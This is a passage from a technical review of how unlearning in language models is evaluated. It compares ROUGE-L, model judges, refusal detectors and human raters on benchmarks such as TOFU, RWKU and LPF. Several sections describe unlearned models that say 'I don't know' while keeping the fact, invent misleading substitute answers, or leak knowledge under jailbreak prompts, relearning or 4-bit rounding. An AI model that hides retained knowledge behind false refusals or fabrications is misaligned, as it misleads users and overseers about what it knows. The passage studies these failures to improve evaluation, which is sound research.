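R-TOFU scores how well the final answer hides the fact by combining ROUGE-L with two measures of meaning, the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the two texts and the probability that one text implies the other. Maccoby and Wang report that refusals naming the author get only 0.30 to 0.50 out of 1. Most of the loss comes from cosine similarity, which is about 0.75 because the refusal and the stored answer share a topic. If the score is the harmonic mean of one minus each measure, a refusal with a ROUGE-L of 0.30, a cosine similarity of 0.75 and an implication probability of 0 gets 0.47. Setting ROUGE-L to 0 would raise the score only to 0.50, while setting cosine similarity to 0 would raise it to 0.88. Replacing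 word overlap with cosine similarity would therefore make the error on refusals worse.

Some of TOFU's stored answers are themselves refusals. Maccoby and Wang count four among the 400 questions about the 20 forgotten authors. One, about the authors whom Moshe Ben-David admires, begins "There is no definitive information available". A model that replies that it has no such information is both refusing and answering correctly. Maccoby and Wang put the ROUGE-L of such replies near 1, but under the rules of rouge_score their sample refusal matches only five of the 13 reference words they print, a recall of 0.38. These four questions can change the mean over all 400 by at most 0.01, so they matter more to someone who checks individual high-scoring answers for leaks.

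Refusals also compare badly with nonsense. To score a reasoning trace, R-TOFU matches each stored sentence with the most similar sentence the model wrote and averages the results:

stepwise recall = (1/M) × Σ over stored sentences j of max over generated sentences i of recall(i, j)

Maccoby and Wang compared their method with R²MU, which pushes a model's internal representation of the forbidden reasoning towards random values. Their method doesn't change the model's weights. It monitors the reasoning as the model writes it, cuts it off at the first sentence that leaks, and inserts a learned signal that steers the model towards a refusal. R²MU mostly produced strings of punctuation. On 385 of the 400 questions (96.2%), the garbled trace scored as more thoroughly forgotten than the coherent one that ended in a refusal. One minus stepwise recall averaged 0.93 for R²MU and 0.77 for the refusals.

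When asked about an award, the refusing model began its trace with two sentences identical to stored ones. One restated the question, and the other was "Let me start by recalling what I know about him." Neither contains a fact about the author, but these two matches out of 12 stored sentences account for 0.17 of the trace's 0.35 recall. Maccoby and Wang have a stake in this comparison because their method produces the refusals, but anyone can repeat the calculation.

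### Planting wrong answers or inducing refusals

When the refusal is short, overlap works strongly in its favour. Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, tried to make Llama-3.1-8B forget people who have Wikipedia articles, two at a time, and averaged the results over five pairs. They compared NPO with two other methods:

- WHP+, which plants wrong answers. A teacher model writes passages about unrelated people, the researchers put the target's name into them, and the student model learns from the result.
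- DF-MCQ, their own method. They generate 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions about each person and train the model to give every option the same probability. A second loss term holds the model to its original choices on questions about other people.

DF-MCQ's training data contain no refusals, yet the model began to respond that it had no information about the person. After each pass through the data, Sun and colleagues prompted the model for a passage about the person, and they adjusted the learning rate so that the model would refuse. The refusal rate in the table is therefore partly a result of their tuning. Recall is scored out of 100, and the multiple-choice questions have five options.

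| Method | Recall, forget set | Refusal rate, forget set | Recall, retain set | Multiple-choice accuracy, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 53.04 | 0% | 91.17 | 74.26% |
| NPO | 35.23 | 0% | 76.85 | not tested |
| WHP+ | 21.01 | 9.23% | 90.12 | 36.73% |
| DF-MCQ | 10.70 | 92.72% | 90.34 | 18.86% |

Sun and colleagues attribute the gap between 21.01 and 10.70 to words that a wrong answer shares with the reference, such as those both take from the question. Asked where Benedetto Varchi was born, the WHP+ model replied that he "was born in New York City, New York, USA". The DF-MCQ model replied that it couldn't find any information on him. If the stored answer were "Benedetto Varchi was born in Florence", the wrong answer would match five of its six words, and the refusal would match only the two words of his name. Their recalls would be 0.83 and 0.33, though neither reply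 gives his birthplace. Since no answer can score below 0, the mean of 10.70 implies that DF-MCQ's refusals averaged at most about 11.5.

The methods ranked in the same order on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Recall fell from 51.86 to 28.23 with WHP+ and to 17.48 with DF-MCQ, which made the model refuse 88.17% of the questions.

Sun and colleagues' main claim is that ROUGE-L cannot distinguish removal from what they call obfuscation, in which the model keeps the fact and covers it with false ones. Both can produce answers that differ from the reference, and so both get good scores. As evidence, they report that the WHP+ model chose the right option on a multiple-choice test 36.73% of the time, when chance would give 20%, even though its forget-set recall of 21.01 suggested substantial forgetting. The result varied greatly between pairs of people. Accuracy fell from 100% to 18% for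 one pair and rose from 49% to 72% for another.

This supports the claim about WHP+ but is weaker evidence that DF-MCQ removed anything. DF-MCQ trains the model to favor no option in multiple-choice questions, so it directly aims for near-chance accuracy on them. A yes-or-no test is a better check because DF-MCQ does not train on that format. When forced to answer, the DF-MCQ model answered yes to 78% of true statements about the forgotten people and to roughly 58% and 66% of two sets of false ones. Some knowledge may have remained, though with only 23 true statements the difference could also be due to chance. The WHP+ model answered yes to every statement, true or false. Across training settings, models with lower ROUGE-L on open questions answered yes more often (a correlation of 0.84 between one minus ROUGE-L and the rate of yes answers). Tuning WHP+ for low overlap thus also trained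 the model to answer yes regardless of the statement.

### Whether an unlearned model should refuse

Sun and colleagues regard refusal as the sign of successful unlearning. They start from the entropy H of the model's answer, a measure of its uncertainty, and require that

H(answer) in the unlearned model ≈ H(answer) in a model trained without the fact

The case for expecting refusals combines a requirement close to the retain-only standard with the premise that a modern chat model will say so when it doesn't have an answer. Refusal follows from the requirement only if that premise is true. On TOFU it is false, because the retain-only models there guess. The premise is more plausible for a chat model asked about an obscure historian, but nobody has a version of Llama trained without that historian's Wikipedia article to test this.

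Other researchers defend refusal without appealing to the retain-only model. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, argue that an unlearned model should be honest about what it no longer knows, and count a fluent substitute for the forgotten fact as dishonest. In their example, after RMU was used to make a model forget Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of its heart risks, the model made up a description of the drug that could mislead a patient. Sun and colleagues' planted answers show a similar danger for the people described. The WHP+ model described the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach as Chancellor of Germany. Someone who asks for erasure might object to an invented biography as much as to a true one. Singh and colleagues give this reason for training their model towards "No idea".

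The opposing view is that an unlearned model should answer as the retain-only model would, even when that answer is a confident wrong guess. *R-TOFU* defines its goal as a model that behaves as if the forget set had never been in its training data. Yet one of the methods it proposes trains the model to reason and then say that it doesn't know, which meets that goal only if the retain-only model would do the same. The main argument against refusing, which Rezaei and colleagues raised about RMU, is that a refusal can reveal what was removed. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026) give the same warning in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*.

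A refusal can also be false, because a model may say "I don't know" when it still has the fact. That misleads the user about the model, so by Gu and colleagues' own standard it isn't honest either. They found this with IDK+AP, a method that trains models to refuse forget questions. The model refused often but kept a high accuracy on multiple-choice questions about the same material. Singh and colleagues tested a similar method on RWKU. In the worst case over reworded questions, the model still answered 74.8% of direct questions correctly, compared with 78.6% before unlearning. Training a model to refuse doesn't always leave this much knowledge accessible, since Singh and colleagues' own method also trains towards a refusal and left only 6.1%.

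*Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) treats forgetting and refusing as separate goals for models that handle both images and text. The model should decline questions about forgotten people and still answer other questions. When it has to choose among options for a question about a forgotten person, it should rank the correct one neither first nor consistently last. A model that always ranks the correct answer last has learned to avoid it, and anyone who notices can recover the answer by reversing the ranking.

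The target overlap score is still the floor under the retain-only standard, but under the honesty standard it is the overlap of a suitable refusal, which could be 0 or 0.40 depending on its wording. Under the honesty standard, the score is therefore of little use without a separate count of refusals.

### Counting hedged and contradictory answers

Under Singh and colleagues' worst-case rule, a fact counts as retained if it appears in any of the model's answers, even a hedged one. An unlearned model that answers "I am not certain, but I believe the capital is Paris" still reveals the fact it was supposed to have lost. Lucky guesses also count as retained, so scores under this rule need to be compared with those of a retain-only model, as with TOFU's yes-or-no questions.

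Maccoby and Wang apply the same principle within a single answer. Their model judge chooses among four labels, and if more than one fits, the earliest in this order wins:

1. Leak: the answer states the stored fact, in full or in part, in any wording.
2. Hallucination: it gives a different fact instead.
3. Collapse: it is empty, repetitive or incoherent.
4. Refusal: it declines, expresses ignorance or goes off topic.

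The order settles most awkward cases. "I can't help with that. The capital of France is Paris" is a leak, although it opens with a refusal. "The capital of France is Paris. No, it is Lyon" is also a leak, because it gives the reader two answers, one of which is right. "I don't know. Maybe Paris?" is a leak as well. Their ROUGE-L recalls are 1.00, 1.00 and 0.17, so a threshold on ROUGE-L would miss the last one. Under the judge's instructions, repeating a name from the question isn't a leak, and a reply expressing uncertainty is a refusal when the stored answer also expresses uncertainty.

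"The capital of France is not Paris" fits none of the labels well, because it neither states the fact nor names another city. If "information" in Singh and colleagues' rule means the claim that Paris is the capital, the answer should count as forgotten, and a check that only searches for the word "Paris" would misclassify it. A reader can learn little from a single denial. But if a model denies Paris whenever someone proposes it and accepts other cities, it reveals the answer in the way Chen and colleagues describe, and only a set of questions can show this.

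Some models refuse at first and give way when someone asks again. Gu and colleagues measure this by putting a follow-up question to the model after each refusal:

rate after two rounds = share refused in the first round × share of those refused again

Gu and colleagues tested unlearned models on biology questions from WMDP in two rounds. A model unlearned with RMU and then trained to say "I don't know" refused 63.41% of the questions at first, but only 26.17% in both rounds. Their own method, which shifts the model's internal state towards the one it has when refusing, led to refusals on 60.86% at first and 45.42% in both rounds. When they applied it after BLUR, which like RMU scrambles internal representations, the model refused 64.31% at first and 63.00% in both rounds.

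A model that abandons its refusal in the second round may be guessing because it has lost the knowledge, so the change is not necessarily a leak. The test counts whether the model refuses again, so researchers would have to compare the second reply with the stored answer to find out whether it reveals the fact. A ROUGE-L score computed only on the first reply would miss any leak in the second.

### Detecting refusals

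To detect refusals, Au and colleagues score each reply in two ways and keep the larger score. The first score is 1 if the reply matches any word pattern on a list of common refusals, such as "I cannot", "I don't know" or a statement that a topic lies outside the model's training, and 0 otherwise. The second is the reply's highest similarity in meaning to any refusal in a fixed collection.

Such a detector can recognise an unusually worded refusal by its similarity to others, but it gives the full score to any answer that matches a single pattern. "I don't know for sure, but it's Paris" would count as a complete refusal. The detector is safe to use only after a check for the fact itself, so it makes sense that Maccoby and Wang put refusal last in their order.

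A model judge can check both whether an answer states the fact and whether it refuses. Maccoby and Wang had two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, label the same 100 answers, drawn evenly from six unlearning methods. The judges agreed on 94, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.907, where 1 is perfect agreement. About a third of the sample was easy to label, since one method refused every question and R²MU nearly always produced garbled text. If all six disagreements fell among the other answers, the judges agreed on about 91% of those. These figures measure agreement between two models, not agreement with human readers, and the judges could share a mistake.

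Maccoby and Wang also trained a small classifier to find leaking sentences, with refusals among its examples of harmless text. On reasoning traces, its recall and precision were both at least 0.995 for all three sizes of forget set. The largest test covered all 400 forget questions, including those whose traces had been used for training, so the classifier's accuracy on new questions could be lower.

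A detector's errors matter most where refusals are rare. If it recognises a share s of the real refusals and wrongly flags a share a of the other answers, then

reported rate = s × true rate + a × (1 − true rate)

If a refusal detector catches 95% of refusals (s = 0.95) and wrongly flags 3% of other answers (a = 0.03), a true refusal rate of 90% on the forget set would be measured as 86%, a difference that hardly matters. A true rate of 1% on the retain set would be measured as 3.9%. Singh and colleagues report that 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related retain questions were refusals or degenerate text. This rate is low enough to show that their model doesn't refuse all related questions, but a few false positives per hundred answers could account for most of it.

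Definitions of the refusal rate also differ. Sun and colleagues divide the number of refusals by all forget questions, while Maccoby and Wang divide it only by those whose answers didn't leak. When Maccoby and Wang tested a method that trains refusals, the rate was 42.4% with 20 authors to forget. But only 16.5% of the answers were free of leaks, so the model refused about 7% of all questions. Gu and colleagues also count replies that state uncertainty, which could include a hedged answer that gives the fact.

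Even an exact "I don't know" can result from the format of the question. Gu and colleagues added it as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, and models unlearned with gradient ascent or related methods chose it very often. The models chose the fifth option about as often when it was "I like the weather in California" instead. When Gu and colleagues shuffled the options, the NPO model picked "I don't know" 19.24% of the time and the sentence about the weather 17.65%, both close to the 20% expected from chance.

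## Agreement with human readers and model judges

How much these errors matter in practice depends on how often ROUGE-L disagrees with someone who reads the question, the stored answer and the reply. Two groups tested this on unlearned models and reached nearly opposite conclusions. Singh and colleagues found that ROUGE-L matched human judgement poorly. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, found that it correlated very closely with a model judge's scores. Much of the difference probably comes from the test questions and the judge that each group used.

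### Six raters and a model judge

Singh and colleagues use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as their judge. Given the question, the stored answer and the reply, it judges whether the reply is correct, yes or no. It checks that the reply contains every key piece of information, with particular attention to names, dates and numbers. A reply that refuses to answer but still reveals a key name counts as correct.

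Six people checked the judge's verdicts on 360 replies to LPF questions from the models in the main experiment. They saw the question, the stored answer, the reply and the verdict, and said whether the verdict was right. All six gave the same response for 96.7% of the replies, and pairs of raters agreed 97.8% of the time on average.

The 96.7% measures how often the raters agreed with one another, not the judge's accuracy. If all six had thought a verdict wrong, that reply would still have counted as unanimous. Singh and colleagues also report that the judge's verdicts agreed well with the raters' in a cross-tabulation. But the raters saw each verdict before giving their own opinion, which makes agreement more likely than if they had graded the replies independently.

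The two reported figures, unanimity on 96.7% of 360 replies and 97.8% average pairwise agreement, are inconsistent if six people rated each reply. Raters disagreed on 12 replies. Six yes-or-no votes make 15 pairs, and six of those pairs agree even in a three-to-three split, so the average would be at least (348 + 12 × 6/15) / 360, or 98.0%. With three raters per reply, one of the three pairs agrees in a two-to-one split, and the average is (348 + 12 × 1/3) / 360, or 97.8%, as reported. Perhaps only three people rated each reply.

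Most of these replies were probably easy to grade. The main experiment covers nine models, including the original, and their worst-case accuracies on the forget set average 18%. If the sample drew equally from all nine, a judge that marked every reply wrong would have been right at least 82% of the time. Several of the models mostly repeated single tokens or wrote "No idea", which are easy to mark wrong. Only a small part of the sample tests the judge's reliability on partly correct replies and unusual names.

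For ROUGE-L, an earlier version of the paper gives an ROC curve (short for receiver operating characteristic) over 400 queries. To draw one, choose a threshold, accept every answer whose ROUGE-L is at least that high, and compare the result with the human labels:

true positive rate = correct answers accepted / all correct answers

false positive rate = wrong answers accepted / all wrong answers

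Each threshold gives one point, and lowering it from 1 to 0 traces a curve from accepting nothing to accepting everything. A score that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one reaches a true positive rate of 1 while the false positive rate is still 0. The area under this curve, the AUROC, is here the chance that a correct answer outscores a wrong one. Among the three answers about France, the wrong one, Marseille, outscores both correct ones, so any threshold that accepts a correct answer also accepts Marseille, and the area is 0.

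A yes-or-no judge has no threshold to vary, so it gives a single point rather than a curve. Singh and colleagues describe the ROUGE-L curve as poorly aligned with the human labels and the judge as almost optimally aligned. The curve covers all thresholds, so a better threshold would not have made ROUGE-L agree well with the labels on these answers.

### Separating the scorer from the question on RWKU

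When Singh and colleagues compare ROUGE with their own protocol on RWKU, they change both the scoring method and the questions. ROUGE scores replies to the benchmark's own questions, while the judge scores the worst case over many rewordings. Another of their tables gives the judge's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, so the two changes can be examined separately. The two tables can be combined because both cover Phi-3 Mini with ten people to forget at once, and their worst-case figures are identical for the four methods they share. For gradient ascent, both use the lowest learning rate.

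| Method | Question type | ROUGE | Judge, same questions | Judge, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | blanks | 4.7 | 4.8 | 22.3 |
| Direct preference optimisation | blanks | 22.5 | 31.9 | 48.2 |
| NPO | blanks | 22.5 | 33.7 | 55.4 |
| Gradient ascent | blanks | 40.1 | 44.0 | 73.3 |
| Gradient difference | direct | 1.6 | 0.0 | 22.1 |
| Direct preference optimisation | direct | 19.6 | 28.2 | 42.0 |
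| NPO | direct | 22.3 | 24.4 | 50.4 |
| Gradient ascent | direct | 34.6 | 40.5 | 68.7 |

For NPO on the blanks, replacing ROUGE with the judge adds 11.2 points, and rewording the questions adds another 21.7. For gradient difference, changing the scorer adds only 0.1 points and rewording the questions adds 17.5. Averaged over the eight rows, changing the scorer adds about 5 points and changing the questions adds about 22. Less than a fifth of the gap between ROUGE and the worst case therefore comes from ROUGE. Even a perfect reader would have missed the rest if they saw only the replies to the original questions.

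As on LPF, part of this gain comes from the extra attempts, since the original model gained 32.6 points on the blanks and 17.5 on the direct questions. Gradient ascent, NPO and gradient difference gained more than the original model on the direct questions, but no unlearned model did on the blanks.

Mean ROUGE also includes partial credit, which accuracy does not. If c is the share of replies that the judge accepts, then

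mean recall = c × (mean recall of accepted replies) + (1 − c) × (mean recall of rejected replies)

Errors in both directions can cancel, so a small difference between the columns doesn't show that ROUGE scored the individual replies correctly. When mean recall is well below c, the share of replies the judge accepted, it does limit how high the accepted replies can have scored on average. For NPO on the blanks, c is 0.337 and mean recall is 0.225. Even if every rejected reply scored zero, the accepted ones averaged at most 0.225 / 0.337, or 0.67. If the judge was right to accept them, ROUGE scored these correct answers at least 33% too low on average. For direct preference optimisation, the limit is 0.71 on the blanks and 0.70 on the direct questions.

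This is the clearest sign of false forgetting on RWKU, though its cause is uncertain. The models may have reworded the facts, or the rouge package that RWKU uses may have missed a name because a comma was attached to it. NPO's limit on the direct questions is much milder, at 0.91. Gradient difference shows the opposite error most clearly, because the judge rejected all its replies to the direct questions and ROUGE still gave them 1.6 points.

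### Few methods change places

Singh and colleagues present the comparison as evidence that ROUGE misranks unlearning methods. They rank the four methods above, JensUn, and a method that trains the model to refuse. On the blanks, the only change from the ROUGE ranking is that direct preference optimisation and NPO no longer tie. On the direct questions, the only change is that JensUn and gradient difference swap the top two places.

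On the same fill-in-the-blank questions, the judge and ROUGE rank the four methods in the table in the same order. On the direct questions, they disagree about the order of NPO and direct preference optimisation, but they agree again in the worst case. The reported percentages are consistent with a test of about 131 direct questions, so the judge's gap between these two methods is five replies.

ROUGE was therefore good enough here to rank methods that lie far apart, such as gradient difference and gradient ascent, but it could not separate methods near zero. On the direct questions, gradient difference has a ROUGE score of 1.6 and JensUn 1.8, yet in the worst case the model's answers still contain 22.1% of the facts after gradient difference and 6.1% after JensUn. Even when ROUGE ranks methods correctly, it can understate how much knowledge remains. NPO's score of 22.5 on the fill-in-the-blank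 questions is a third lower than the judge's estimate on the same questions and less than half the worst-case estimate.

### Close agreement on TOFU

Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on all of TOFU, then used four unlearning methods to make it forget two authors: NPO, SimNPO (a simplified NPO), RMU, and AltPO (which also rewards plausible alternative answers). They asked each resulting model the 40 forget questions in eight ways, which gave 1,280 replies. Their judge, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model also fine-tuned on TOFU, gives each reply a leakage score between 0 and 1, and they count anything above 0.2 as a leak.

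The judge's scores and ROUGE-L had a Pearson correlation of 0.924, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. Gupta and colleagues defined a sharp disagreement as a judge score above 0.6 with a ROUGE-L below 0.4, and found 27 (2.1% of the replies). This definition catches facts stated in new words but misses wrong answers that reuse the reference's wording, which should have a high ROUGE-L and a low judge score, so the total number of disagreements may be larger.

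ROUGE is likely to agree with human readers and model judges on TOFU, because models fine-tuned on it often leak a fact by reciting a memorised sentence, which any of these scoring methods can detect. In *The Illusion of Progress*, the models had not been fine-tuned on the reference answers, and ROUGE sometimes accepted far fewer replies than the model judge did.

Recitation also inflates the correlation itself. Suppose a share p of the replies recite the reference and the rest miss it, the mean score differs by d between the two groups on both measures, and within each group both measures vary with a standard deviation s. If the two measures are completely unrelated within each group, the correlation over all replies is still

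r = p(1 − p)d² / (p(1 − p)d² + s²)

With p = 0.5, d = 0.7 and s = 0.1, the correlation is 0.92. A correlation as high as the reported one could therefore arise if the two scorers agreed only on which replies were recitations and their scores were unrelated on the replies that are hard to grade. The 1,280 replies surely don't divide this neatly, but the reported correlation alone can't rule out that the scorers agree only on recitations.

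### Ten replies read by a person

Gupta and colleagues knew that two automatic scores can agree and both be wrong, so one of them read ten replies without seeing the scores or which method had produced each reply. The table lists all ten in order of the judge's score. The last column gives each reply's ROUGE-L recall, calculated for this comparison using the rules of rouge_score.

| Reply | Human label | Judge's score | Recall |
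|---|---|---|---|
| Correct gender of an author | clear leak | 0.953 | 1.00 |
| Wrong professions for both parents, in the reference's sentence | no leak | 0.739 | 0.81 |
| A prize, in the reference's exact words after a short preface | clear leak | 0.646 | 1.00 |
| The influence of an author's parents, likewise | clear leak | 0.629 | 1.00 |
| An author's themes, likewise | clear leak | 0.412 | 1.00 |
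| A vague account of an author's work, right in part | partial leak | 0.214 | 0.42 |
| Wrong genre | no leak | 0.213 | 0.41 |
| Correct personal detail, then about 140 words of disclaimers | clear leak | 0.190 | 0.44 |
| Invented book titles | no leak | 0.189 | 0.35 |
| A statement that the model has no details | no leak | 0.150 | 0 |

With the cut-off at 0.2, the judge agreed with the reader on seven of the ten answers. No other cut-off would have agreed with the reader on more than eight, because a wrong answer had the second-highest score and a clear leak scored between two other wrong answers. A cut-off of 0.5 on recall would also have agreed with the reader on seven.

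The judge makes mistakes similar to those of an overlap score. It gave 0.739 to a reply that used the reference's sentence but changed the professions from florist and game developer to architect and journalist. Three replies that contained the reference word for word scored lower. The judge also marked down the correct personal detail when it came with a long string of disclaimers, much as F1 would. If such cases are common among the 1,280 replies, part of the 0.924 reflects errors that the judge and ROUGE-L share.

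The audit covered ten replies, picked to include every method and a wide range of scores, so it can't establish how often this happens. Gupta and colleagues say that it should not be read as an estimate of the judge's accuracy. It was stricter than the six-rater study in one respect, because the reader labelled the replies without knowing the judge's scores. A more convincing study would have several readers label hundreds of randomly drawn replies under the same blind conditions.

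### Judging replies in other languages

For questions translated into seven languages, Gupta and colleagues replaced the judge with a ROUGE-L threshold, counting a reply as a leak if it scored above 0.3. They found 33 leaks in 1,116 replies (2.95%). In the English test, the judge had marked between 72.8% and 84.3% of replies as leaks, depending on the method. They warn that the two results come from different measures and that nobody had checked the 0.3 threshold against human readers.

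The choice of scorer could explain some of the contrast between languages. None of the four models leaked in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, but rouge_score deletes all three scripts, along with Cyrillic, so a reply written entirely in them would score 0. In German, the leak rate was exactly 10% for all four methods. A German reply to the question about an author's gender would match four of the seven words in "Author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti is male" by repeating his name, for a recall of 0.57. It would therefore count as a leak whichever gender it gave.

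Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, built a benchmark covering 174 combinations of language and script, where a word-matching score designed for English would be of little use. They used a model judge to sort the generated answers into full leaks, partial leaks, gibberish and replies that switch language. They measured text similarity with chrF++, which compares short runs of characters as well as words. It therefore still works when words change their endings or the script has no spaces, but like ROUGE, it measures similarity of wording rather than factual accuracy.

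They unlearned three models with different choices of training languages and asked questions in English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese. Between 25% and 32% of the replies leaked the fact in full, and between 47% and 57% disclosed at least part of it. Partial leaks added 22 to 25 percentage points to the leak rate in each of the nine comparisons. Counting them can almost double the reported leak rate, a larger effect than switching from ROUGE to the judge had on RWKU.

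Other studies differ on whether a partial answer counts as a leak. Maccoby and Wang's judge counts a partial statement of the fact as a leak, and so did Gupta and colleagues when they compared their reader's labels with the judge's. Singh and colleagues' judge looks for every key piece of information, so it should reject a reply that gives only one parent's profession. This difference rarely matters on LPF, where most answers are a single name or date, but it can matter on TOFU, where answers often contain several facts.

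ROUGE-L gives partial credit for matching words, regardless of how much of the answer is correct. If the reference answer names both parents' professions in 16 words, the reply "Her father was a florist" is half right but matches only four of them, for a recall of 0.25. A reply that invents both professions but matches 13 of the words has a recall of 0.81.

### How a judge's errors add up

Singh and colleagues repeated part of their evaluation with two other judge prompts and with a newer judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash. Worst-case accuracy on LPF rose by one fact for each model, from 76% to 77% for the original model and from 12% to 13% for the RMU model. These small changes suggest that the choice of prompt mattered little, but both judges are Google Gemini models and may make the same mistakes. Maccoby and Wang's comparison was stronger in this respect because their two judges came from different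 companies.

On RWKU, about 1% of the replies got no usable verdict because the judge returned something other than yes or no, or because the call to it failed. Singh and colleagues dropped the affected questions, about 1.5% of the total, for every method.

Worst-case scoring is much more sensitive to a judge's errors than an average is. If the judge wrongly accepts a share a of the wrong answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that a forgotten fact looks remembered after k attempts is

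1 − (1 − a)^k

On LPF, each fact gets about 30 attempts, because each of 15 rewordings is asked in two ways. A judge error rate of 1% would then make 26% of the forgotten facts look remembered. The real rate must have been far lower for JensUn, which ended with none of 100 facts remembered after some 3,000 replies, but a model trained to say "No idea" gives a judge few chances to err. A model that makes fluent guesses is a harder test. The 26% figure also assumes that errors are independent, and it is probably too high because a judge that accepts a near miss on one rewording will probably accept it on others.

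If readers have measured the judge's errors, a researcher can correct an average leak rate by solving the formula for refusal detectors for the true rate. If the judge detects 95% of real leaks and accepts 3% of wrong answers (a = 0.03), a reported leak rate of 6% corresponds to a true rate of 3.3%. Measuring a precisely enough takes many human labels. Even if the judge rejected all 100 wrong answers that readers checked, a could still plausibly be as high as 3%. That uncertainty is tolerable for an average over single replies, but for a worst case over 30 independent attempts, an error rate of 3% would make 60% of the forgotten facts look remembered.

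## Whether the score separates models that know from models that do not

The comparisons with human readers and model judges test the score on single replies. Researchers usually report the mean score over a few hundred replies, where errors on single replies may cancel, and treat it as a measure of how much the model still knows. Checking the mean requires models whose knowledge is known beforehand. Unlearned models can't be used for this because we don't know what they still know.

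### Keeping the order under attack

Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, tried to do without such models. They attacked unlearned models in ways that might bring out hidden knowledge, and compared each metric's scores before and after. An attack may well raise every score, but they argued that if a metric tracks what the models have stored, the scores before and after should lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other, so that the models keep their order.

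They covered 24 combinations of model, forget-set size and unlearning method on TOFU, and measured the fit to a line with the Pearson correlation. There were four attacks:

- a prompt designed to get round the model's restraint (a jailbreak)
- reading out the model's middle layers through an extra output layer
- a little further training (relearning)
- replacing 5% of the tokens in the target text with random ones.

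Relearning disturbed the metrics more than the jailbreak or the random tokens did, and ROUGE-L was the least stable metric under all three. The most stable was extraction strength, which measures how little of the stored answer a model must see before it completes the rest exactly.

A stable order under attack is weak evidence that a metric measures knowledge, because a useless score, such as the number of words in each answer, might also keep its order.

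### Sixty models with known contents

Dorna and colleagues therefore trained models for the purpose, 30 with the facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 without. All are copies of Llama-3.2-1B, and all of them also learned the question-answer pairs about the other 180 authors. Within each group of 30, the training data came in three versions:

| Models with the facts | Models without the facts |
|---|---|
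| the original question-answer pairs | nothing about the 20 authors |
| the pairs with reworded answers | the same questions with wrong answers |
| biographies of the 20 authors | biographies of celebrities |

Training each version at five learning rates, for either five or ten passes through the data, gives ten models per version. A metric then scores all 60 models on the 400 forget questions. Its "faithfulness" is the AUROC, here the chance that a randomly chosen model with the facts scores higher than a randomly chosen model without them. ROUGE's faithfulness is 0.79, which means it orders about 711 of the 900 possible pairs correctly.

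The training data make both of ROUGE's errors likely. A model trained on reworded answers may say "Paris is the capital of France" and score 0.67, while one trained on wrong answers may say "The capital of France is Marseille" and score 0.83. If all the models in those two groups behaved like this, ROUGE would rank all 100 pairs between them in the wrong order. It misranked 189 pairs, so other groups must overlap too. On TOFU, even models without the knowledge score around 0.4, which leaves little room between their scores and those of models that have it.

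Faithfulness is computed from average scores, so a metric can do well on it while being nearly useless on single answers. Suppose the scores of single answers have a standard deviation of 0.25, and knowing the facts raises the average score by only 0.05. Then an answer from a model with the facts outscores one from a model without them 56% of the time. The mean of 400 independent answers has a standard deviation of only 0.0125, so the model with the facts would have the higher mean more than 99% of the time. Even with averaging, ROUGE's faithfulness was only 0.79, probably because models differ in style, and averaging over more questions does not remove those differences.

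The two pools also contain no unlearned models. None of the 60 models was trained to refuse or damaged until it wrote nonsense, so the test doesn't cover models that have the facts but don't state them. Dorna and colleagues use a second kind of check for such cases.

### Two stress tests

They took roughly 400 models unlearned with eight methods and kept those that had lost no more than 20% of their utility and scored as unlearned on the metric under test. The cut-off was the score that best divided the two pools of 30. They then changed each model and scored it again. A jump in the score suggests that the model had the knowledge all along and the metric had failed to detect it.

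One change is to store the weights in 4 bits, which rounds each to one of 16 values. Rounding adds no information about the authors, but it can wipe out the small weight changes through which unlearning hid a fact. The other change is relearning, in this case one pass of training on the forget set itself. Any model will improve from that, so the comparison is with a retain-only model given the same training. If "gain" means the score after relearning minus the score before, then

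Q = min(1, score before rounding / score after rounding)

R = min(1, gain of the retain-only model / gain of the unlearned model)

An unlearned model whose ROUGE rises from 0.40 to 0.50 after its weights are rounded gets a Q of 0.80. If relearning raises the unlearned model's ROUGE by 0.40 and the retain-only model's by 0.10, R is 0.25. Dorna and colleagues print the fraction in Q inverted, which would penalise a falling score, but their text makes clear that a rise should count against a metric.

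They combine the numbers with harmonic means:

robustness = 2QR / (Q + R)

overall = 2 × faithfulness × robustness / (faithfulness + robustness)

ROUGE has a Q of 0.93 and an R of 0.48, so its robustness is 0.64. Its overall score is 0.70. A metric that gave every model the same number would score almost as high, at 0.67, with a faithfulness of 0.5 and full marks for robustness. Dorna and colleagues chose the harmonic mean partly to exclude such a metric, but such a metric would still have beaten two of the twelve they tested.

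Nearly every metric scored close to 1 on a third check, which read answers out of a middle layer of the model, and the total excludes this check.

### ROUGE and its rivals

| Metric | What it measures | Faithfulness | 4-bit weights | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | share of the stored answer the model completes exactly after the shortest sufficient opening | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
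| Exact memorisation | share of the stored answer's tokens the model predicts correctly, given those before | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | probability of a reworded correct answer against that of a wrong one | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased probability | probability of a reworded stored answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Paraphrased ROUGE | ROUGE with a paraphrase in the test | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 0.72 |
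| Probability | probability of the stored answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE | word overlap with the stored answer | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Jailbreak ROUGE | ROUGE when the reply has to begin "Sure, here is the answer:" | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.69 |

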